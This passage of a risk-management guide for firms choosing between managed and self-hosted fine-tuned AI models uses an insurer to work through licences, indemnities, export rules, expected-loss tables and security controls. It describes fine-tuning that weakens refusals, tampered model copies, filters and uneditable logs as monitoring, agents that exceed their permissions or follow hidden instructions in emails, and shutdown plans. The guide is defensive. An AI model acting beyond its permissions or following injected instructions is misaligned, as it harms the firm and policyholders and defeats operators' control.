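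A licence may set different terms for an assistant used by employees and the same assistant on a public website, so the insurer should reread the terms before making an internal tool public. It should also check the licence on any outside dataset used for tuning. Some of these licences require anyone who builds on the data to share the result, though it is uncertain whether this applies to a model trained on the data.

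A licence may also exclude the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of a model if it builds the model into a system for the EU market after the developer has clearly ruled out its use there. The firm would then have a provider's duties even if it had not changed the model's weights, and it would probably be in breach of the licence too.

Orrick advises developers of commercial models to require customers to report modifications, supply documentation, accept audits and pay any fines that result from the customer's breach. These developers can also limit the kinds of fine-tuning they allow. Open-source developers have less freedom because they can lose the Act's exemptions if their licence restricts modification too heavily, although the guidelines permit reasonable restrictions for safety.

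The insurer can ask for similar terms when a contractor tunes a model on its behalf. The contract should name the exact starting model and require a record of the training data, safety results from before and after tuning, and notice of any later change. It should also state who pays if the contractor started from an altered copy. Without these terms, the insurer may be legally responsible for a tuned model even though only the contractor has the evidence about it.

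### Indemnities and the limits of managed terms

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Cooley warns that a self-hosted model may come without one for outputs that infringe copyright or are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. If a self-hosted assistant wrongly tells 300 policyholders that their claims will succeed, the insurer will usually be unable to recover its losses from anyone else.

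A managed service often gives the customer more protection than self-hosting, but the indemnity is limited. Large providers commonly offer to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's outputs, but often exclude customers who turned off the provider's filters, broke its usage rules or altered the output. Providers much less often promise to cover losses from a wrong answer, and many contracts cap the provider's total liability at about a year's fees.

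Suppose the insurer pays €200,000 a year for a managed model, and a faulty batch of letters costs it €1 million. If the provider's liability is capped at one year's fees, the insurer would bear at least €800,000 of the loss even if the provider accepted full blame. If the contract promised nothing about accuracy, the insurer would probably bear the whole loss. The indemnity is therefore a good reason to prefer a managed model for work with a high risk of copyright claims, such as advertising, but a poor reason to prefer one for decisions on insurance claims.

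A managed-service contract can also require the provider to protect data and report breaches. If the insurer has such a contract with a company that hosts open-weight models, it should check whether the contract covers the model's behaviour or only the servers.

If a customer changes a safeguard, it should ask the provider in writing whether the indemnity still applies, even if the provider approved the change. The standard indemnity might cover only the default settings, and a security team with permission to use a model with looser filters might not find this out until after a claim.

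### Export controls and American rules

US rules matter less to a firm that tunes a model for its own use, but they can affect which models it can obtain and where it can run them. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned access to models on Anthropic's own servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

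Before a firm deploys a model, Cooley recommends checking who owns the developer, where it trained the model and whether trade restrictions apply to either. Many leading open-weight models come from China, and Cooley treats foreign origin as a reason for more checks, not a bar to use. A firm with government contracts or sensitive data may need a further security review. It should also have a plan in case the rules change after it has built the model into its work.

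The White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models reportedly don't apply to open weights, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the US government reviewed an open-weight model before its release.

If the insurer wants to copy its tuned model to a subsidiary in another country, it should ask its lawyers whether export or privacy rules apply to that version. The original model may be freely available, but that doesn't settle the question, because the tuned version is private and may contain traces of confidential data.

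## A worked choice between a managed and a self-hosted model

Few of the changes businesses make to a model are large enough to trigger the EU's rules for model developers, so a firm usually has to decide for itself how much loss of safety to accept. Published frameworks for managing AI risk help with the procedure but leave the firm to set the numbers. To compare a managed model with a self-hosted one, the firm can list the ways each could go wrong and estimate the average yearly cost of each problem.

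### What the frameworks cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of any kind of AI, in January 2023. NIST is revising it, but the changes the White House requested in July 2025 (removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change) do not concern modified models.

The NIST framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It warns that a risk measured early in a system's life may look different later, and that a firm using a pre-trained model may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. Both warnings apply to a model that a firm has tuned. The framework deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept.

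NIST deals with modification more directly in its July 2024 supplement on generative AI. It advises firms to reassess a third-party model after fine-tuning it, after connecting it to a document search, or before using it for a purpose that the first tests did not cover. It also advises them to record how they adapted the model, and notes that access to the untuned version helps them work out what caused a change in behaviour. It recommends minimum thresholds for approving a deployment but leaves each firm to set its own. The insurer's release test would meet all of this advice, but a firm could also meet it with a much worse test and approve a badly weakened model.

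ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A vendor's certificate under the standard is evidence about how the vendor manages AI, so a buyer still needs test results for the model it will run.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and campaigners, held a workshop on open models with the software site GitHub in April 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, draws on the workshop to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the "adapter" who fine-tunes it, the service that hosts it and the company that builds an application on it.

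The guidance separates deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from careless or uninformed actions. A firm that tunes a model on old customer letters and never rechecks its refusals is reckless in this sense. Srikumar and colleagues say adapters could try to preserve or strengthen the developer's safeguards, but they treat safety testing as mainly the developer's job and only secondarily the adapter's. For a tuned model these roles should be reversed, because the developer never sees the finished version.

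Srikumar and colleagues also think that a model's openness probably adds little to the risk of toxic, biased or misused output in the applications built on it. This is plausible if the firm runs the original weights behind good filters, but less so if it tunes them several times a year, since each round can weaken the model's refusals.

None of these frameworks settles who should act when a modified model causes harm. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use in place of "artificial intelligence".) For now, a firm has to assign those responsibilities in its own contracts and procedures.

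### Estimating the yearly loss

A pathway is one route by which a model could cause the firm a loss. For each pathway, the firm estimates three numbers and multiplies them:

expected yearly loss = yearly likelihood × chance that controls miss it × loss

The yearly likelihood is the chance that the problem arises at least once during the year. The second number is the chance that the firm's controls fail to catch the problem before it does harm. The loss is the average cost to the firm if they fail, after any compensation it can recover from a supplier.

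Expressing risks in money lets a board compare them with the other risks it considers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance that would help organisations make this comparison for all their technology risks, in terms of finance, reputation and mission. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples wants an assistant that reads claim files and drafts letters to policyholders, which staff check before sending. It could host an open-weight model and tune it four times a year, or use a managed model without tuning it. The figures in this table and in the variations that follow are illustrative.

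| Pathway | Yearly likelihood (illustrative) | Chance that controls miss it (illustrative) | Loss (illustrative) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted: tuning accidentally weakens the model | 0.30 | 0.2 | $400,000 | $24,000 |
| Self-hosted: someone makes an unauthorised change | 0.02 | 0.5 | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Self-hosted: staff install a copy that a stranger has altered | 0.03 | 0.3 | $3 million | $27,000 |
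| Self-hosted total | | | | $71,000 |
| Managed: the provider changes the model or its filters | 0.5 | 0.2 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Managed: extra exposure of data | 0.01 | 1 | $4 million | $40,000 |
| Managed: wrongly refused requests or lost access | 0.2 | 0.5 | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Managed total | | | | $75,000 |

A 0.30 yearly likelihood of accidental weakening corresponds to about an 8.5% chance in each of four tuning rounds (1 − 0.915⁴). If the insurer tuned the model every month, the yearly likelihood would rise to about 0.66 and the self-hosted total to about $99,000. Tuning less often is therefore one of the cheapest ways to reduce the risk.

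The miss rate of 0.2 for tuning is roughly the chance that a 30-question test misses a 5% failure rate. The miss rate for an unauthorised change is higher because an intruder would probably try to hide it. Among the self-hosted pathways, an altered copy has the largest loss because it may come with malicious code that steals claim files.

With the managed model, the insurer can catch some of the provider's changes by repeating its own tests. But it has no control that would stop a thief inside the provider's systems, so the miss rate for data exposure is 1. This row counts only the exposure that the provider adds, since a thief could also steal the files from the insurer's own servers. For a firm with weak security, the added exposure could be zero, or the provider could even be safer. The last pathway has a miss rate of 0.5 because the insurer's fallback is staff who can write the letters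 by hand, and enough of them will be free only about half the time.

If the insurer fine-tuned the managed model, it would have to add the $24,000 for accidental weakening, perhaps reduced to account for the provider's own checks. That would bring the managed total to as much as $99,000. An open-weight model run by a hosting company needs its own table, with some pathways from each option and a lower figure for lost access.

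The firm must count each incident only once. If an intruder replaces the approved model with an altered copy from Hugging Face, the incident belongs under either unauthorised change or altered copies, not both. The firm can still add up expected losses from pathways that tend to occur together, because averages still add correctly.

### How easily the ranking changes

Self-hosting comes out $4,000 cheaper, but that difference is far too small to decide between the two models. The totals would be equal if the yearly likelihood of extra data exposure were 0.9% instead of 1%, and nobody at the insurer can estimate it that precisely.

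Modest improvements change the totals by much more than $4,000. If the insurer doubles the number of test questions in each important category from 30 to about 60, the chance of missing a 5% failure rate falls to about 0.05. This cuts the expected loss from accidental weakening to $6,000 and the self-hosted total to $53,000. If the insurer also negotiates a shorter storage period with the managed provider, and this halves the likelihood of data exposure, the managed total falls to $55,000. The insurer would prefer the managed model if it made only the second improvement, but making both would again leave the totals close, with the self-hosted total $2,000 lower.

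The insurer can test the ranking more thoroughly by assuming that each of the six expected losses in the original table is either half or double its estimate, which gives 64 combinations. Self-hosting is cheaper in 34 of them (53%), so the original table is little better than a coin toss as a guide to the choice. With the longer release test, self-hosting is cheaper in 47 (73%), although the managed model is still cheaper in more than a quarter of the combinations.

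The table is more useful for deciding what to do next. Writing 30 more questions for each category reduces the expected loss by $18,000 a year and probably costs much less than that. Data exposure is the largest item, so before choosing, the insurer should focus on the provider's storage terms and its own security record. Refining the estimate for lost access would hardly affect the result.

A comparison is also unfair if it counts planned improvements for only one option. A team that already wants to self-host may include every control it intends to build, but judge the managed model on the provider's standard terms. The insurer should assess each option with the controls it would actually pay for, and include their cost.

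### Limits of the estimates

The likelihoods are mostly guesses. If the insurer has had no unauthorised change to a model in five years, it can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 45%, assuming the chance stayed the same throughout. The 2% in the table is therefore a judgement about how attackers and staff behave. People from different departments should make their estimates separately before discussing them, so that the first number mentioned does not influence the others. They should give ranges, because single figures would suggest more certainty than they have.

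A firm that leaves out a risk because it can't measure it is in effect assigning that risk an expected loss of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. NIST notes that difficulty in measuring a risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low.

Average losses also don't show the risk of rare, severe losses. In the original table, self-hosting has about a 1.9% chance each year of a loss of $2 million or more, from an unauthorised change or an altered copy. The managed option has a 1% chance of such a loss, but the loss is $4 million. Over ten years, the chances rise to about 17% for self-hosting and 10% for the managed option. An insurer that could absorb $3 million but not $4 million may reasonably prefer to self-host even if self-hosting has a higher expected loss, while a large insurer might choose the option with the lower average. The firm should ask separately whether it could survive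 the worst outcome and whether its own insurance would cover the loss.

The loss column includes only what the insurer pays, but other people can lose money too. Suppose a weakened assistant wrongly assures 300 policyholders that their claims will succeed, and staff fail to notice. If each policyholder spends $3,000 on repairs and never recovers it, together they lose $900,000. With the table's likelihood and miss rate for accidental weakening, this adds $54,000 to the expected yearly harm (0.30 × 0.2 × $900,000), more than twice the insurer's own expected loss from that pathway. The managed option can also harm outsiders, because a data leak would make policyholders' files public.

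NIST includes harm to individuals, communities and society in its definition of risk, and notes that the people harmed may not be users of the system. The insurer can record these harms in a separate column to keep them distinct from its own losses. For some of them, it should set a fixed limit instead of a monetary value. For example, it could decide not to deploy an assistant that discloses medical details in any test, however much money the assistant saves.

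The table leaves out criminal misuse of open-weight models, which the insurer's choice hardly affects. It also leaves out the cost of computers and staff, the provider's fees and the quality of the letters. For most firms, the difference between the two options on any one of these would be worth more than $4,000 a year. If the risks are as close as in this example, the firm can reasonably choose on cost and quality, provided it could survive the worst loss under the option it picks.

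### Controls for a self-hosted model

A firm that hosts its own model has to protect the weights itself, although much of the work is ordinary computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a general catalogue of controls against threats including hostile attacks and human error. Model weights need some extra care because nobody can tell what has changed by reading the file.

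The first control is to restrict who can write to the folder where the weights are stored. The server that runs the model only needs to read the weights, so the insurer can give it read-only access. A separate release process, which few people can start, puts new versions in place. The same restriction should cover the system prompt, the filter settings and any small set of added weights from LoRA tuning. These added weights can change the model's behaviour without altering the original file, so checking that file's hash would not reveal them.

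Two-person approval means that one person proposes a change and another must approve it before the release process will accept it. Software should enforce the rule, because someone in a hurry can ignore a written policy. The approver needs to see the new file's hash, the model's history and the results of the release test. An approver who sees only a file name and a button adds very little protection. The insurer can approve in advance a return to the previous version, so that one person can do it alone in an emergency.

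The insurer should run its filters on a different server from the model, under a different administrator, so that a person who changes the model's weights cannot also turn off the filters. This works only if every request has to pass through the filters, so the network should block direct connections to the model. The insurer also has to decide whether the assistant should keep running when the filter server breaks down. For letters to policyholders, stopping the assistant for an hour is safer than running it without filters. Many filters are also AI models, and their weights need the same write restrictions.

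Logs are useful only if the people they might incriminate can't edit them. The assistant can send its logs to a separate system where the model's operators can't change or delete them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists securing the monitoring systems and retaining evidence among its ten voluntary practices. Each log entry should identify the exact model, added weights, system prompt and filter version that produced the reply. If the insurer later discovers that someone replaced the model on 3 March, it can find every letter the replacement drafted and write to those policyholders. The logs will contain personal data, so the insurer also has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

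Finally, the insurer should limit the claims assistant's tools to opening the file for one claim and saving a draft. The assistant should not be able to send letters, approve payments or open other files. Separate software should enforce these limits, so that the system prompt is not the only barrier.

| Control | Pathways it affects | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Unauthorised change; altered copy | An administrator, or someone with an administrator's password, can still replace the model |
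| Two-person approval | Unauthorised change; altered copy; tuned versions that failed a test | Two people can collude, or the approver can stop looking closely |
| Filters that run separately | All three self-hosted pathways, by blocking some harmful replies | Filters miss false but polite statements, such as a wrong promise of payment |
| Logs that operators can't edit | All three, by shortening the time before someone notices | Harm occurs before anyone reads the logs |
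| Limits on tools | All three, by reducing the loss | Staff may approve a bad draft |

The last residual risk, automation bias, is easy to underestimate. NIST describes it as people's tendency to defer too much to automated systems. A claims handler who has approved 500 good drafts is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first. The insurer can measure this by adding a few drafts with known mistakes each month, counting how many the staff catch, and removing all the test drafts before they reach a policyholder.

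Suppose restricted access and two-person approval halve the likelihood of an unauthorised change, to 0.01, and cut the likelihood of an altered copy to 0.01. With the longer release test, the expected loss is then $6,000 for accidental weakening, $10,000 for unauthorised changes and $9,000 for altered copies, a total of $25,000. The two access controls account for $28,000 of the reduction. If they cost $60,000 a year in staff time, they are too expensive for this assistant alone, judging only by expected loss. But the same storage, approval process and staff can protect other models. Spread over five self-hosted models, the controls would cost $12,000 per model. The case for self-hosting is therefore weaker for a firm that plans to host only one model than for one that plans to host many.

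### An internal summariser

The answer can change when the same model does a different job. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests in its guidance for examiners that controls should depend on the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, more than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). The guidance is for banks, but the reasoning applies equally to an insurer.

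Suppose the insurer wants a model to summarise claim files for its own staff. Weakened refusals would do little harm, because claims handlers rarely ask for anything dangerous and no policyholder sees the summaries. The insurer might put the loss from accidental weakening at $20,000 and from an unauthorised change at $100,000. With the other figures as before, those two pathways total $2,200 a year. An altered copy could still contain malicious code, so that pathway stays at $27,000 a year, and the self-hosted total is about $29,000.

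For the managed option, the insurer might estimate the loss from a provider's change or a refusal at $10,000 each. Together, those pathways cost $2,000 a year. The provider still receives the claim files, so the $40,000 for data exposure remains. That brings the managed total to $42,000, and self-hosting looks better.

If the model summarises only published court decisions, a leak would cost almost nothing. The managed total falls to about $2,000, while the self-hosted total stays at about $29,000 because malicious code could still spread to other systems. The choice therefore depends on how confidential the documents are, and the strength of the model's refusals hardly affects it. If the insurer self-hosts, it should run the developer's official release without tuning, to avoid accidentally weakening its safeguards. The main thing left to check is then where the model file came from.

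### An agent with network access

An agent that can act on other computers needs a different calculation. Suppose it handles 200 tasks each working day, or about 50,000 a year, and exceeds its permissions once in 10,000 tasks. The insurer should expect about five such incidents a year, so it should use this expected number instead of a yearly likelihood, which is no longer informative. If the controls miss 2% of the incidents and each missed one costs $500,000, the expected loss is $50,000 a year (5 × 0.02 × $500,000). If they miss 10%, it is $250,000.

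The insurer cannot show by testing that an agent fails as rarely as once in 10,000 tasks. As a rule of thumb, that would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the tasks would have to resemble the agent's real work. It is more practical to assume that the agent will sometimes exceed its limits and to spend the money on containing it, whether it is managed or self-hosted.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. The practices include shutting down unwanted activity and checking that containment works before restarting the agent. The insurer should therefore be able to cut off the agent's network access without relying on the agent, and should practise doing so.

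The agencies define a control incident as one in which the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a customer's email falls outside this definition, though the damage may be the same. The insurer's response plan has to cover both, since staff may not know for days which kind they are dealing with.

Some agents should not go into service. NIST advises organisations to stop using a system that poses an unacceptable risk until they can manage that risk. For an agent with access to live payment systems, the insurer should write down in advance which events would require it to shut the agent down, such as a single unapproved payment or the loss of the agent's logs, and name the person who can order the shutdown.

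### A security research team

A team that studies malicious code often benefits from weaker refusals, and its most expensive risk may be that a managed model stops helping during an attack. If the yearly likelihood of this is 0.8, the team has no good alternative in half of those cases, and each such case costs $500,000 in extra damage and delay, the expected loss is $200,000 a year.

The team can use both options, relying on a managed model with vetted access for most work and keeping a tested open-weight model ready on its own servers as a fallback. If the fallback fails one time in ten, the expected loss from refusals and lost access falls to $40,000.

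The fallback creates a new pathway, because a colleague might connect the permissive model to something else, such as the customer help desk. With a likelihood of 0.1, a miss rate of 0.5 and a loss of $400,000, this pathway adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss. The two pathways now total $60,000 a year, compared with $200,000 without the fallback, so the fallback is worth having if it costs less than about $140,000 a year to run and adds no other large risk.

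The team can reduce the new risk with little effort by configuring the model's server to accept connections only from the team's network. The logs should go to someone outside the team. If the team has altered the weights, it should keep them off shared drives and public sites.
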